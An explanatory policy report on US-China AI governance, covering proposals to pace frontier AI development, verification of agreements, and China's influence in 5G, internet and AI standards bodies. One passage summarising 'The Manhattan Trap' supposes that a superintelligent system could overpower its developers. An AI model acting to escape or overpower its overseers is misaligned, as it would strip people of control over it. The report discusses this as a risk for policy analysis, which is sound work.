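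- Limits on pace would hold back development itself. They would cost the most and offer the biggest reward for cheating, because a country that broke them in secret might gain a lead.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests of powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, might come later.

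### What American and Chinese documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, corporate white papers and companies' reports on their models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and tagged 430 passages by risk or governance method. Two authors then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

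| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; tests of models, including simulated attacks |
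| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strong on matters that neither government would find very controversial, but weak on disclosure and on controls over computing power, which a limit on the pace of AI development would probably need.

The two countries often use the same words to mean different things. American officials wanted to know whether a model makes a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than the internet alone does. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned AI-designed chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. American companies promised to bring in outside testers, while Alibaba treated them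 as an option for companies that can't do the checks themselves. US reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while Chinese registration rules cover services that could influence public opinion.

The American half of this comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some American policies, including work in standards bodies and limited talks with Beijing, to outlast changes of president. They also acknowledge that the topics two governments already agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

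### Sharing research without sharing capabilities

Critics of cooperation fear that China would gain more from it than knowledge of how to make AI safe. This worry is reasonable because some safety research has other uses. A method for making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons can reveal information about them.

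Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the danger of cooperating depends on the topic. They consider whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They find two areas well suited to cooperation, namely ways of verifying what an AI developer has done and shared protocols. Developers could, for example, follow an agreed procedure for reporting accidents without disclosing how they trained their models. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War while remaining rivals.

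China also learns a lot from American AI without cooperation. ChinaTalk describes a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with American models, mostly about software engineering and long tasks. A workshop on incident reports would add little to that. But Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data available to such campaigns by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards hold, careless research exchanges will matter more, because Chinese companies will have fewer other ways to learn.

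### Safety standards as a channel

American and Chinese engineers already work together in standards bodies, so these are an obvious place to agree on tests. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on reliability, robustness and simulated attacks, either in an existing body such as ISO or in a new forum. Under their proposal, these talks would cover only ordinary product safety, since companies from both countries increasingly sell AI abroad. Dangerous capabilities would be left to the governments. They also suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing the origin of content, bring in Chinese companies or open a separate dialogue with them.

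In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort proposes that AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, help write international safety standards. Fort argues that they are suited to this because they have technical expertise, official status and a mandate to work with other countries. The paper describes three ways they could do it. They could work among the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, a group that excludes China. The institutes of the United States and other signatories could also negotiate standards with China, or institutes could work in a forum open to every country. Fort thinks all three could run at the same time.

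The United States and China build most of the leading models, and if they negotiated directly, they could then take an agreed draft to SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. But since Fort wrote, the Trump administration has renamed the American institute CAISI, and it now publishes estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Its Chinese counterparts may wonder whether it is working with them on safety or assessing them for a competitor.

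The 2024 exemption from export controls gives standards work a legal advantage, but a test may be long out of date for the latest models by the time a committee publishes it. Committees would probably do better to standardize things that change slowly, such as what counts as an incident or what a test report must contain.

### Why winning a race could defeat its purpose

Shared tests and standards would leave the race itself in place. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. They start from what supporters of a race already believe:

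1. Superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this and act rationally.
3. A government that sees its rival about to win therefore has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project, so racing makes war between great powers more likely.
4. A system able to defeat a rival's armed forces might also be able to overpower its developers, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
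5. If the developers do keep control, a small group will hold power that courts, legislatures and voters may be unable to check. A democracy could win the race and cease to be one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries would be better off if both held back than if they raced. They call this a trust dilemma, in which a government races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it knew that the other would hold back.

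Committed racers can't easily dismiss this argument, because it rests on their own main premise. It is less persuasive to people who expect AI to bring gradual commercial and military gains with no single moment of victory. The argument also depends heavily on its fourth step. A government that believes in the military advantage but trusts its engineers to keep control may still prefer winning to mutual restraint. Trump seems closer to this view. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

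### Calls for pacing from within the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reports that Amodei was among the signatories.

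The open letter's signatories wanted preparations for a possible slowdown but did not yet call for one. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this distinction broadened support for the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Danny Sawyer of Google suspected that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter contains no specific request to China and no plan for what to do if China refuses.

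Amodei's September essay set out three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, mostly proposes US legislation. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments and tests, compulsory access for evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. He still wants Washington to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

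If China refused, Amodei would rely on the American lead. In September he opposed slowing down alone while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. The rules he proposed in November would bind American companies whatever China did, and he expects stricter export controls to give those companies room to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. In early December congressional leaders cleared all three for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

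This plan may need more time than is available. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates of the American lead are shorter than that. ChinaTalk is more hopeful that the United States could regulate without a deal, because it expects limits on American computing power or automated research to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Amodei also hopes that widening the lead over three to five years would make negotiations easier, but his own warning about the botnet gave a timeframe of six to twelve months.

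Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead could provide. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If Beijing still seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down.

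The group's model suggests that domestic measures alone would delay the full automation of AI research only slightly. A 60-to-90-day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay it by about two months. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept the wait in place throughout. The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which would delay full automation by an estimated two or three days. These estimated delays to automation are middle values from very wide ranges.

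Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to get China to negotiate. Amodei wants bargaining power, and Lifland would begin with a show of good faith. *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers", according to Romero. This suggests chip controls make offers of cooperation harder to believe. Beijing could also respond to tighter controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains. But a pause might fail too, since Beijing could use the time to catch up.

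### Cheating and verification

A government could sign a limit on the pace of AI development and secretly exceed it. One reply is that inspectors would have relatively few places to look. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so an agreement between them would cover about 90%. The article recommends checks against covert development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents. It proposes starting with voluntary pledges and working towards binding rules and an international enforcement body.

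Counting data centres is easier than finding out what happens inside them, because the same chips can be used to run models for customers or to train a forbidden one. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to address this by examining a company's training process as well as its finished models. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that American companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies hesitate to show their work to evaluators they invited, neither government is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon.

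Verification would be easier if the two governments agreed to limit something they could measure. Lifland prefers capping the computing power used for AI research to blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Lifland also thinks disputes over whether a model is too risky are unavoidable given the current science, and they would surely be worse between rivals. Senator Elizabeth Warren says the chip bills would require tags on exported American chips to show which country they go to. Those tags could also help inspectors count computing power under an agreement, but they would not cover the chips that Huawei makes.

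Rules on reporting AI incidents need less checking because a violation harms the other side less. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting such incidents. If Beijing failed to report an accident, Washington would be no worse informed than it would be without a hotline, unless U.S. officials took the silence as proof that nothing had happened.

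## Whether Chinese participants have changed what standards say: 5G, internet protocols and surveillance

Supporters of Western leadership assume that China's committee posts and proposals change the content of standards. This assumption is easier to check than most claims about the rivalry because standards bodies keep records. Four Chinese efforts have left enough evidence to judge: Huawei's campaign for its preferred error-correcting code in 5G, a plan for a new internet protocol, a group of standards on camera surveillance, and a rival to Wi-Fi's security.

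### Error correction in 5G

A radio signal picks up interference on its way to a phone, so some of its ones and zeros arrive wrong. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the phone find and correct the errors. The crudest code sends every bit three times and has the phone take the majority value, which triples the length of the message. Mobile companies have long relied on this general kind of redundancy, according to Horizons' *Meet the chips behind 5G’s polar codes*, but good codes need far fewer extra bits. Every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which data can travel reliably, called the Shannon limit, and engineers judge a code partly by how close it comes to that limit.

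Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in 1960 as a doctoral student at MIT. Each check in the code covers a small group of bits that should add up to an even number. A phone finds the groups that don't, revises its estimates of the bits in them, and repeats this until every group does. The hardware of the time could not handle this much calculation, and engineers largely ignored the codes until the 1990s.

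Polar codes are much newer. Erdal Arıkan, a professor at Bilkent University in Turkey, published the first paper on them in 2008. His method combines bits so that some positions in the message become more reliable and others less. Suppose half of the transmitted bits go missing at random. By combining two bits, the sender can create one position that the phone loses if either bit goes missing (75% of the time) and one that it loses only if both do (25%). Another round gives four positions with failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, nearly every position is either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts the data in the good positions and fills the others with values the phone already knows.

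3GPP chose between these codes at three meetings in the second half of 2016. Qualcomm led support for LDPC and Huawei led support for polar codes, while LG and NEC favoured turbo codes, the type used in 4G, according to TechNode (2018). Companies did not divide by nationality. In August the Chinese phone makers Vivo, Xiaomi and Oppo supported a proposal to use LDPC for data. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone signed a Huawei proposal that kept polar codes under consideration, and CATT, a Chinese research company, and Ericsson backed turbo codes.

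At the October meeting in Lisbon, Ericsson, Orange, Sony and several others warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which nobody had yet used in a commercial product. Their paper, 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), also mentioned concerns about LDPC, and some of its sponsors had their own reasons to prefer turbo codes. The companies then voted on which code to use for the data channel, which carries users' videos and web pages. Huawei was the only company to choose polar codes alone. Most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of LDPC and polar codes, but LDPC won.

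In Nevada the following month, polar codes were chosen for the control channel, which carries short instructions on when and how a phone should receive its data. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts". Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) presented it as a major advance for Beijing's standards policy.

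Huawei had won the control channel, which carries less traffic than the data channel but isn't necessarily less valuable. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* points out that the basic LDPC patents have expired, while polar patents remain in force. A 5G phone must read the control channel before it can receive data, so its maker can't avoid polar codes.

In this case a Chinese company almost certainly changed an important standard. Without Huawei, 3GPP would probably have chosen another code for the control channel, because no other large company pushed as hard for polar codes. Huawei did not need a large share of the committee posts to achieve this. Teleanu puts China's share of chairs and vice-chairs in 3GPP's technical groups at 19% in 2017, below the American share of 25%. China's share reached 36% only in 2021, long after the decision.

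### The dispute over Lenovo's vote

The Lisbon vote caused a scandal in China a year and a half later, in May 2018, when someone posted the details on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Nationalists accused the Chinese computer maker Lenovo of betraying its country by voting for LDPC alone. Tensions were already high because Washington had recently banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Nearly 100 Chinese companies and their founders defended Lenovo, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*.

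Lenovo gave two different explanations for its votes. Huang Ying, a vice president, said that standards debates were mainly technical and commercial and that many other Chinese companies had also supported LDPC, according to China Policy's *global 5G standards*. But Liu Chuanzhi, the company's founder, wrote that Lenovo had "resolutely" chosen polar codes in the later vote on the control channel, even though it had little polar-code technology of its own. He said it had considered China's industrial cooperation and development.

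Liu's letter is the best public evidence that national loyalty influenced a 5G vote, but it does not prove that Beijing gave an order. Liu was defending his company against charges of treachery, so he had a strong reason to make an ordinary commercial decision sound patriotic. The October vote in Lisbon also counts against the report that Chinese delegates had instructions to support Huawei regardless of which company employed them, because not all of them did.

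Even a united Chinese group could not have imposed polar codes. Chinese organisations made up only 185 of 3GPP's 764 members (24%) as late as October 2021, far short of the 71% of votes that a contested proposal needs. But the same rule lets any group with 30% of the votes block a proposal, so a Chinese group with a few foreign allies could hold out for a compromise. This may help explain why 5G ended up using both codes.

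The scandal may have affected later votes more than any instruction affected this one. Chinese companies now know that a vote against Huawei can lead to public accusations of disloyalty, so they may avoid casting one even without instructions from a ministry.

### New IP at the ITU

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that computers use to address packets of data and pass them between networks. Engineers develop it at the IETF. In September 2019, four Chinese organisations asked ITU-T to start planning a "new protocol system". The ITU's record of *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) lists them as Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

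Huawei argued that existing protocols could not meet the demands of future applications. Its presentation accompanying the proposal sketched a network with addresses of varying length and packets that carried "contracts" telling equipment along the route how to handle the packets. It also described "ManyNets", in which gateways would connect many separate networks. The proposal's backers had not drafted a standard.

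Critics first questioned whether anyone needed a new system. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the IETF, recommended letting an ITU group already studying future networks finish its work, then taking its examples to the bodies responsible for each technology. Engineers thought they could solve most of the problems by improving the existing protocols. Because New IP could not work directly with today's internet, operators would have had to run two systems side by side and pay for gateways between them.

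The larger fear was political control. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, warned that under Huawei's design every router on the traffic's path could identify which user was doing what. *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, by Pollock and Taylor, described the design as an architecture built for surveillance. It also included a "shut-off protocol", which Huawei said would let a network under attack send a request to the attacker's network to stop the traffic. The company denied wanting to change how the internet is governed.

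Teleanu found the surveillance motive plausible but unproven. Internet providers can already identify users and cut them off, though New IP might have made both easier. Nobody could settle the argument because the effect on privacy would have depended on details that Huawei had not written. The objection to working on New IP at the ITU was stronger because it did not depend on those details. Work there would have given governments a formal say in the internet's basic design that they do not have at the IETF.

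The ITU dealt with the proposal slowly. Its advisory group sent it to all the study groups for comment on 27 September, in a notice titled *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019). In July 2020 the supporters renamed the idea "Future Vertical Communication Networks" but kept the wording of their proposed study questions, according to *Internet Evolution Approaches* (2022). ETNO, the European telecoms operators' association, opposed the plan under both names.

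ITU-T's study groups need general agreement to take on a new topic, and New IP's supporters could not get it. In December 2020 the two relevant groups rejected the proposed study questions and decided to stop discussing New IP at least until the ITU's standards assembly in March 2022.

Some of the ideas in New IP returned in smaller proposals. Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, submitted a paper to the IETF on the shortcomings of current packet forwarding and was still revising it in June 2021. In March 2021 ITU-T received proposals for a "polymorphic network", which their sponsors presented as a possible model for 6G. Pollock and Taylor mention reports of test networks involving more than 40 Chinese universities. Participants told Teleanu that the IETF might have taken up parts of New IP if its supporters had not insisted on discussing the whole architecture.

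Posts and government backing were not enough to get New IP past the first stage. A ministry had co-sponsored it, the ITU's secretary-general was Chinese, and Chinese participants held 29% of ITU-T's rapporteur posts, whose holders guide the detailed work on a topic. Pollock and Taylor overstate the danger of an ITU standard when they worry that it would have made banning New IP equipment unlawful under trade rules, because those rules contain a national-security exception.

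### Surveillance standards at ITU-T

In 2019 China Telecom, another state-owned operator, proposed an ITU-T standard on facial recognition for surveillance cameras. The draft covered systems that compare one image with another, search for a face in a library of images, or match two libraries against each other. Its examples included searching for suspects, checking identities at airports and construction sites, and tracking the movements of people who often appeared at a shopping centre.

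European critics objected that such systems could single people out by race, age or skin colour, and that the draft did not clearly forbid the sale of biometric data without consent. They also argued that legislators should decide when facial recognition is acceptable before engineers standardise it. The proposal started on the ITU's fast track, but after several governments pointed to its effects on policy, the ITU moved it in June 2020 to the stricter procedure, under which one state can block a text. The group dropped the proposal in April 2021.

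China had more success with other surveillance proposals. Teleanu found 33 projects with "surveillance" in their titles on ITU-T's agenda during its 2017–2020 study period, all led by editors from Chinese organisations such as Huawei, China Mobile and the camera maker Dahua. By November 2021, ITU-T had approved 15 of them, dropped two and was still studying 16.

Some of the approved texts include the kind of function that made the China Telecom proposal controversial. A 2019 standard on using "big data" in surveillance describes a user who uploads a picture of someone and searches large amounts of video for people with a similar face, clothing colour or build. Another 2019 standard lists face identification and number-plate reading as optional features. Others cover more ordinary matters, such as the protocols that surveillance systems use.

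Chinese companies clearly wrote much of ITU-T's guidance on surveillance. It is harder to say that they changed what it would otherwise have said, because there is little sign that anyone else was trying to write something different. Participants told Pollock and Taylor anonymously that Chinese delegates submitted so many texts that some inevitably got through. If there were too few people to read them all, that would help explain why one famous proposal failed while less publicized ones with similar contents passed. However, a project on facial recognition was not unusual for the multimedia group that handled it, which had worked on video surveillance for years.

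Western countries have also helped to standardise this technology. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee has published more than 100 biometric standards, and companies probably use some of them in surveillance systems. Critics worried about the effects of facial recognition would have to examine those standards too.

### WAPI, China's rival to Wi-Fi security

WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) was an earlier and more openly national project. The Chinese government adopted it in 2003 as its own method for deciding who may join a wireless network and for encrypting traffic. China had a sound technical reason to replace Wi-Fi's original encryption, which had serious flaws. But the government planned to make WAPI compulsory while keeping its encryption algorithm secret, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with approved Chinese companies to sell wireless equipment in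 China. Beijing suspended the requirement in 2004 after American protests.

China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. It competed with 802.11i, the improved security that IEEE had already completed for Wi-Fi. China had only one vote, and in 2006 the national organisations approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China complained of unfair treatment and later revived the proposal, again without success.

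Manufacturers were already building 802.11i into their products, and adding a second, incompatible method would have raised costs without an obvious benefit to customers outside China. China had also published WAPI's algorithm only shortly before the vote, which gave foreign cryptographers little time to look for weaknesses. The earlier attempt to make WAPI compulsory probably hurt its chances too, because foreign companies had seen how the standard might put them at a disadvantage.

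WAPI's failure is weaker evidence about China today, since Chinese companies had far less technology and experience in 2006. But WAPI's supporters were also asking the industry to add a rival to a technology it had already chosen. With polar codes, Huawei offered foreign companies a published method with strong theoretical support, and it accepted half of what it wanted.

### How much of 5G is Huawei's?

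Analysts have also tried to measure influence across all of 5G. Huawei ranks first on some measures and fifth on another, even though the figures are only a year or two apart.

| Measure | Leader | Huawei | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G contributions submitted to 3GPP, January 2020 | Huawei | First | Teleanu |
| 5G contributions approved by 3GPP, 2021 | Huawei | First | Bruer and Brake |
| Chairs and vice-chairs in 3GPP's technical groups, October 2021 | Samsung, 7 | Second, 6 | Teleanu |
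| Patents declared essential to 5G, 2020 | Huawei | First | Teleanu |
| Declared 5G patents, weighted by likely essentiality, 2019 | Ericsson | Fifth | Teleanu |

Contribution counts give small edits and major inventions equal weight, and they favour companies that send many engineers to meetings, as Huawei does. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, Huawei was the first company to lead attendance at 3GPP, the IETF and IEEE's Wi-Fi group. More people produce more documents, so Huawei's lead in approved contributions is good evidence of effort and some competence, but not of how much it shaped the most important features.

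Bruer and Brake (2021), in *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape*, compared Huawei's 22.9% share, apparently of all approved 5G contributions, with its 31% share of the equipment market and concluded that it did not have outsized influence. But if influence over standards helps a company sell equipment, a large market share may partly result from that influence, and using it as the benchmark hides the effect.

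Patent rankings differ mainly because companies declare their own patents essential, often before 3GPP has finished the standard, and a declaration does not prove that a phone maker needs the patent. If one company declares 1,000 patents of which 20% are essential, and another declares 600 of which half are, the first leads the list of declarations but the second has more essential patents, 300 against 200. Analysts who weight the declarations have to estimate those percentages, so their rankings depend on judgement. Bruer and Brake add that some analysts suspect Chinese companies of filing as many patents as possible to improve their reputation.

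The companies rank differently again by royalty rate. Bruer and Brake cite rates of up to $16.25 per phone for Qualcomm and $5 for Ericsson, both reported in 2017, and $2.50 for Huawei in 2021. The dates differ, and companies negotiate their own licences, so the rates don't measure what each one earns. A company with many patents that cover 4G as well as 5G can also charge for both generations in the same phone. In 2019 about 90% of Huawei's patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) applied only to 5G, compared with 69% of Ericsson's.

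This evidence does not support the claim that China controls 5G, and it rules out the idea that Huawei merely floods committees with worthless proposals. The ranking by weighted patents is probably the most useful for estimating who invented the technology that phone makers need, while approved contributions better reflect who drafted the standard. But tracing a particular feature, such as polar codes, back to the people who proposed it is a better way to learn whether a company changed the standard.

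### What 6G inherits from 5G

Huawei's success in 2016 now affects 6G. 3GPP's study of 6G radio takes LDPC and polar codes as its baseline, and engineers are considering extensions to them. 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), from an August meeting in Bengaluru, and *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), from a February meeting in Gothenburg, both give this baseline.

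Companies that want a different code therefore have to show that it is enough of an improvement to justify replacing one that already works. Patents generally last twenty years from filing, so those filed on polar codes around 2016 would expire around 2036, several years after the industry hopes to launch 6G. Keeping the codes could let the patent owners earn money from them for longer. The study is not a finished standard, and 3GPP can still decide otherwise.

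The division of labour also shows that the political rivalry has little influence on the engineering. Apple moderated the control-channel discussion in August 2025. ZTE and Apple jointly moderated the wider discussion of coding in October, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025), and ZTE moderated it alone in February. Moderators collect companies' views and draft possible agreements, which gives them some influence over the wording, but the other companies still have to agree.

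### Where state direction worked

The Chinese state had the most success where few people opposed it. Exovera's CIRA found that China had built its dominant position in ITU-T by taking "non-competitive opportunities", a description that fits the surveillance standards well. It also found that official Chinese documents measure success largely by numbers, such as the number of posts Chinese representatives hold and of Chinese standards that become international ones. By that measure, 15 approved texts are a success whether or not manufacturers use them.

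Government backing did not overcome organised opposition. WAPI had been due to become a compulsory national standard, a ministry endorsed New IP, and a state-owned company proposed the facial-recognition text, yet all three failed. Official sponsorship may even have hurt New IP's chances. Teleanu points out that the European standards body ETSI was working on another network design incompatible with today's internet, which attracted far less attention.

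The polar-code decision is harder to attribute to the state. Beijing wanted Chinese technology in 5G, and patriotic feeling may have won Huawei some votes in Nevada. But Huawei had strong commercial reasons to promote a code it was investing in, and it needed foreign companies to agree. The government's broader support for research and standards work may have mattered more than any direction it gave on a particular vote.

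An expert from CATARC, a Chinese automotive research centre, convenes the ISO working group on test scenarios for self-driving vehicles. CATARC also led the group's first proposed standard, a foundational document on terms and definitions. Chinese experts had prepared and reviewed drafts at home, which helped China write it. But experts from Japan and Britain reportedly led other projects in the group, and another Chinese proposal failed to win support even though the convenor was Chinese.

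## Who writes the standards for AI and quantum technology

According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the secretariat of SC 42, the committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017 to write international AI standards. ISO lists Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. ANSI also administers SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, which covers information technology. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* reports that JTC 1 has 35 participating countries and more than 4,500 experts. Even in a committee with an American secretariat, nationality is only a rough guide to influence, since Diab worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he became chair.

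Quantum technology has no single committee of comparable importance. Its most widely used standards so far are encryption methods that NIST chose after an open competition, and China is now holding its own competition.

### What SC 42 has published

iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page, counts 45 published standards. They cover general matters such as terminology, data quality and risk management. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which tells an organisation how to manage its use or development of AI:

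1. Senior managers decide which AI activities the system will cover, adopt a policy and assign responsibilities.
2. The organisation assesses its risks and the effects its AI could have on people and society.
3. It chooses safeguards, compares them with a list in the standard, and records why it has left any out.
4. It audits itself, corrects what it finds and repeats the process.

An outside auditor can then check the work and issue a certificate, which a company can show to customers.

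China supplies a substantial minority of SC 42's work. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), more than 100 Chinese experts take part. They convene two of the five working groups, one on data and one on computational methods. They have led six published documents and are leading five more. If the catalogue counts documents the same way, China has led about 13% of what SC 42 has published. These figures come from China's own mirror committee, the national group that prepares Chinese positions for SC 42. ISO doesn't publish authors' nationalities, so a comparable American figure is hard to produce.

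The Chinese-led documents mostly cover routine subjects. Two are overviews of computing methods and devices, and others deal with data quality and measuring classifiers (programs that sort things into categories). One is a reference architecture, the kind of foundational document that CIRA thought had given China influence. But an American chair and secretariat oversee the whole programme, so SC 42 is a poor example of Chinese control.

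### Managing a company or testing a model

A buyer can learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that a company has a process for handling risk, but little about what the company's model can do. Two developers could have equally good processes and identical certificates even if one sold a spam filter and the other sold a system able to break into computer networks.

A test of a model's dangerous abilities has to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts, and should preferably specify what score would be cause for concern. The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 is one such test. ISO and IEC have not published a standard that specifies a test of this kind.

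Standards exist for measuring the ordinary performance of AI systems. One of them, the Chinese-led ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers the assessment of classifiers, where the choice of measure matters a great deal. If 10 of 1,000 messages are dangerous and a filter labels all 1,000 safe, it is 99% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. A standard can help by making developers report both accuracy and the share of dangerous messages caught, but someone else still has to decide how many missed messages are too many.

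SC 42 has also begun a series on testing AI that includes simulated attacks. A general method for running these attacks would not determine which results should stop a model's release. A committee may never settle this, because developers could train their models on any questions it published, whereas government institutes can keep their tests secret and change them quickly. Agreement between American and Chinese engineers in SC 42 is therefore weak evidence that their governments agree about the most dangerous models.

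### China's own AI standards

China is writing domestic AI standards much faster than international ones. SESEC reports that the number in the national plan rose from 280 in July 2025 to 344 in December. The recent priorities are commercial and include protocols for AI agents, grades for how "intelligent" phones, televisions and glasses are, and a model for judging how well a company uses AI. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are helping to lead the work on that model. An official at the institute that runs the mirror committee described a move towards a "closed-loop" system, in which chips, models and tests all come from Chinese suppliers.

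Chinese drafters borrow from SC 42's work without copying it. A national standard on managing AI risk, published in October 2025, takes its description of the risk management process from an ISO/IEC standard but adds its own risk levels and a way of scoring them. It is formally neither an adoption nor a modified version of the international text.

The best example is SC 42's project on the risks of generative AI, which China leads and experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to. The same experts are the main drafters of a Chinese national standard on the subject. In December 2025, they told colleagues that they would keep the international framework but change the technical content so much that the result would probably not count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first.

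So a text that China was leading internationally did not suit its needs at home. Perhaps foreign delegations had objected to Chinese preferences, or the drafters had not proposed them because they expected objections. Either way, the mismatch is hard to reconcile with the theory that Beijing uses SC 42 to turn its domestic rules into international ones. It also conflicts with China's target of having 85% of its standards match international ones.

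In general AI standards, the two countries increasingly share a vocabulary and a broad outline of good management, but their detailed requirements still differ. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical interoperability, where systems can work together, from regulatory interoperability, where rules overlap enough for a company to meet several at once. For example, China's three national standards on large language models, published in December 2025, support Chinese regulations on chatbots and synthetic media, so a foreign model could exchange data with a Chinese one and still fail to meet the standards. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two standards.

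### Europe, NIST and the ITU

European standards matter more than most because of the EU's AI Act. The Act puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on official European standards for the technical detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they allowed drafters to skip some steps, including the final vote on certain texts. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

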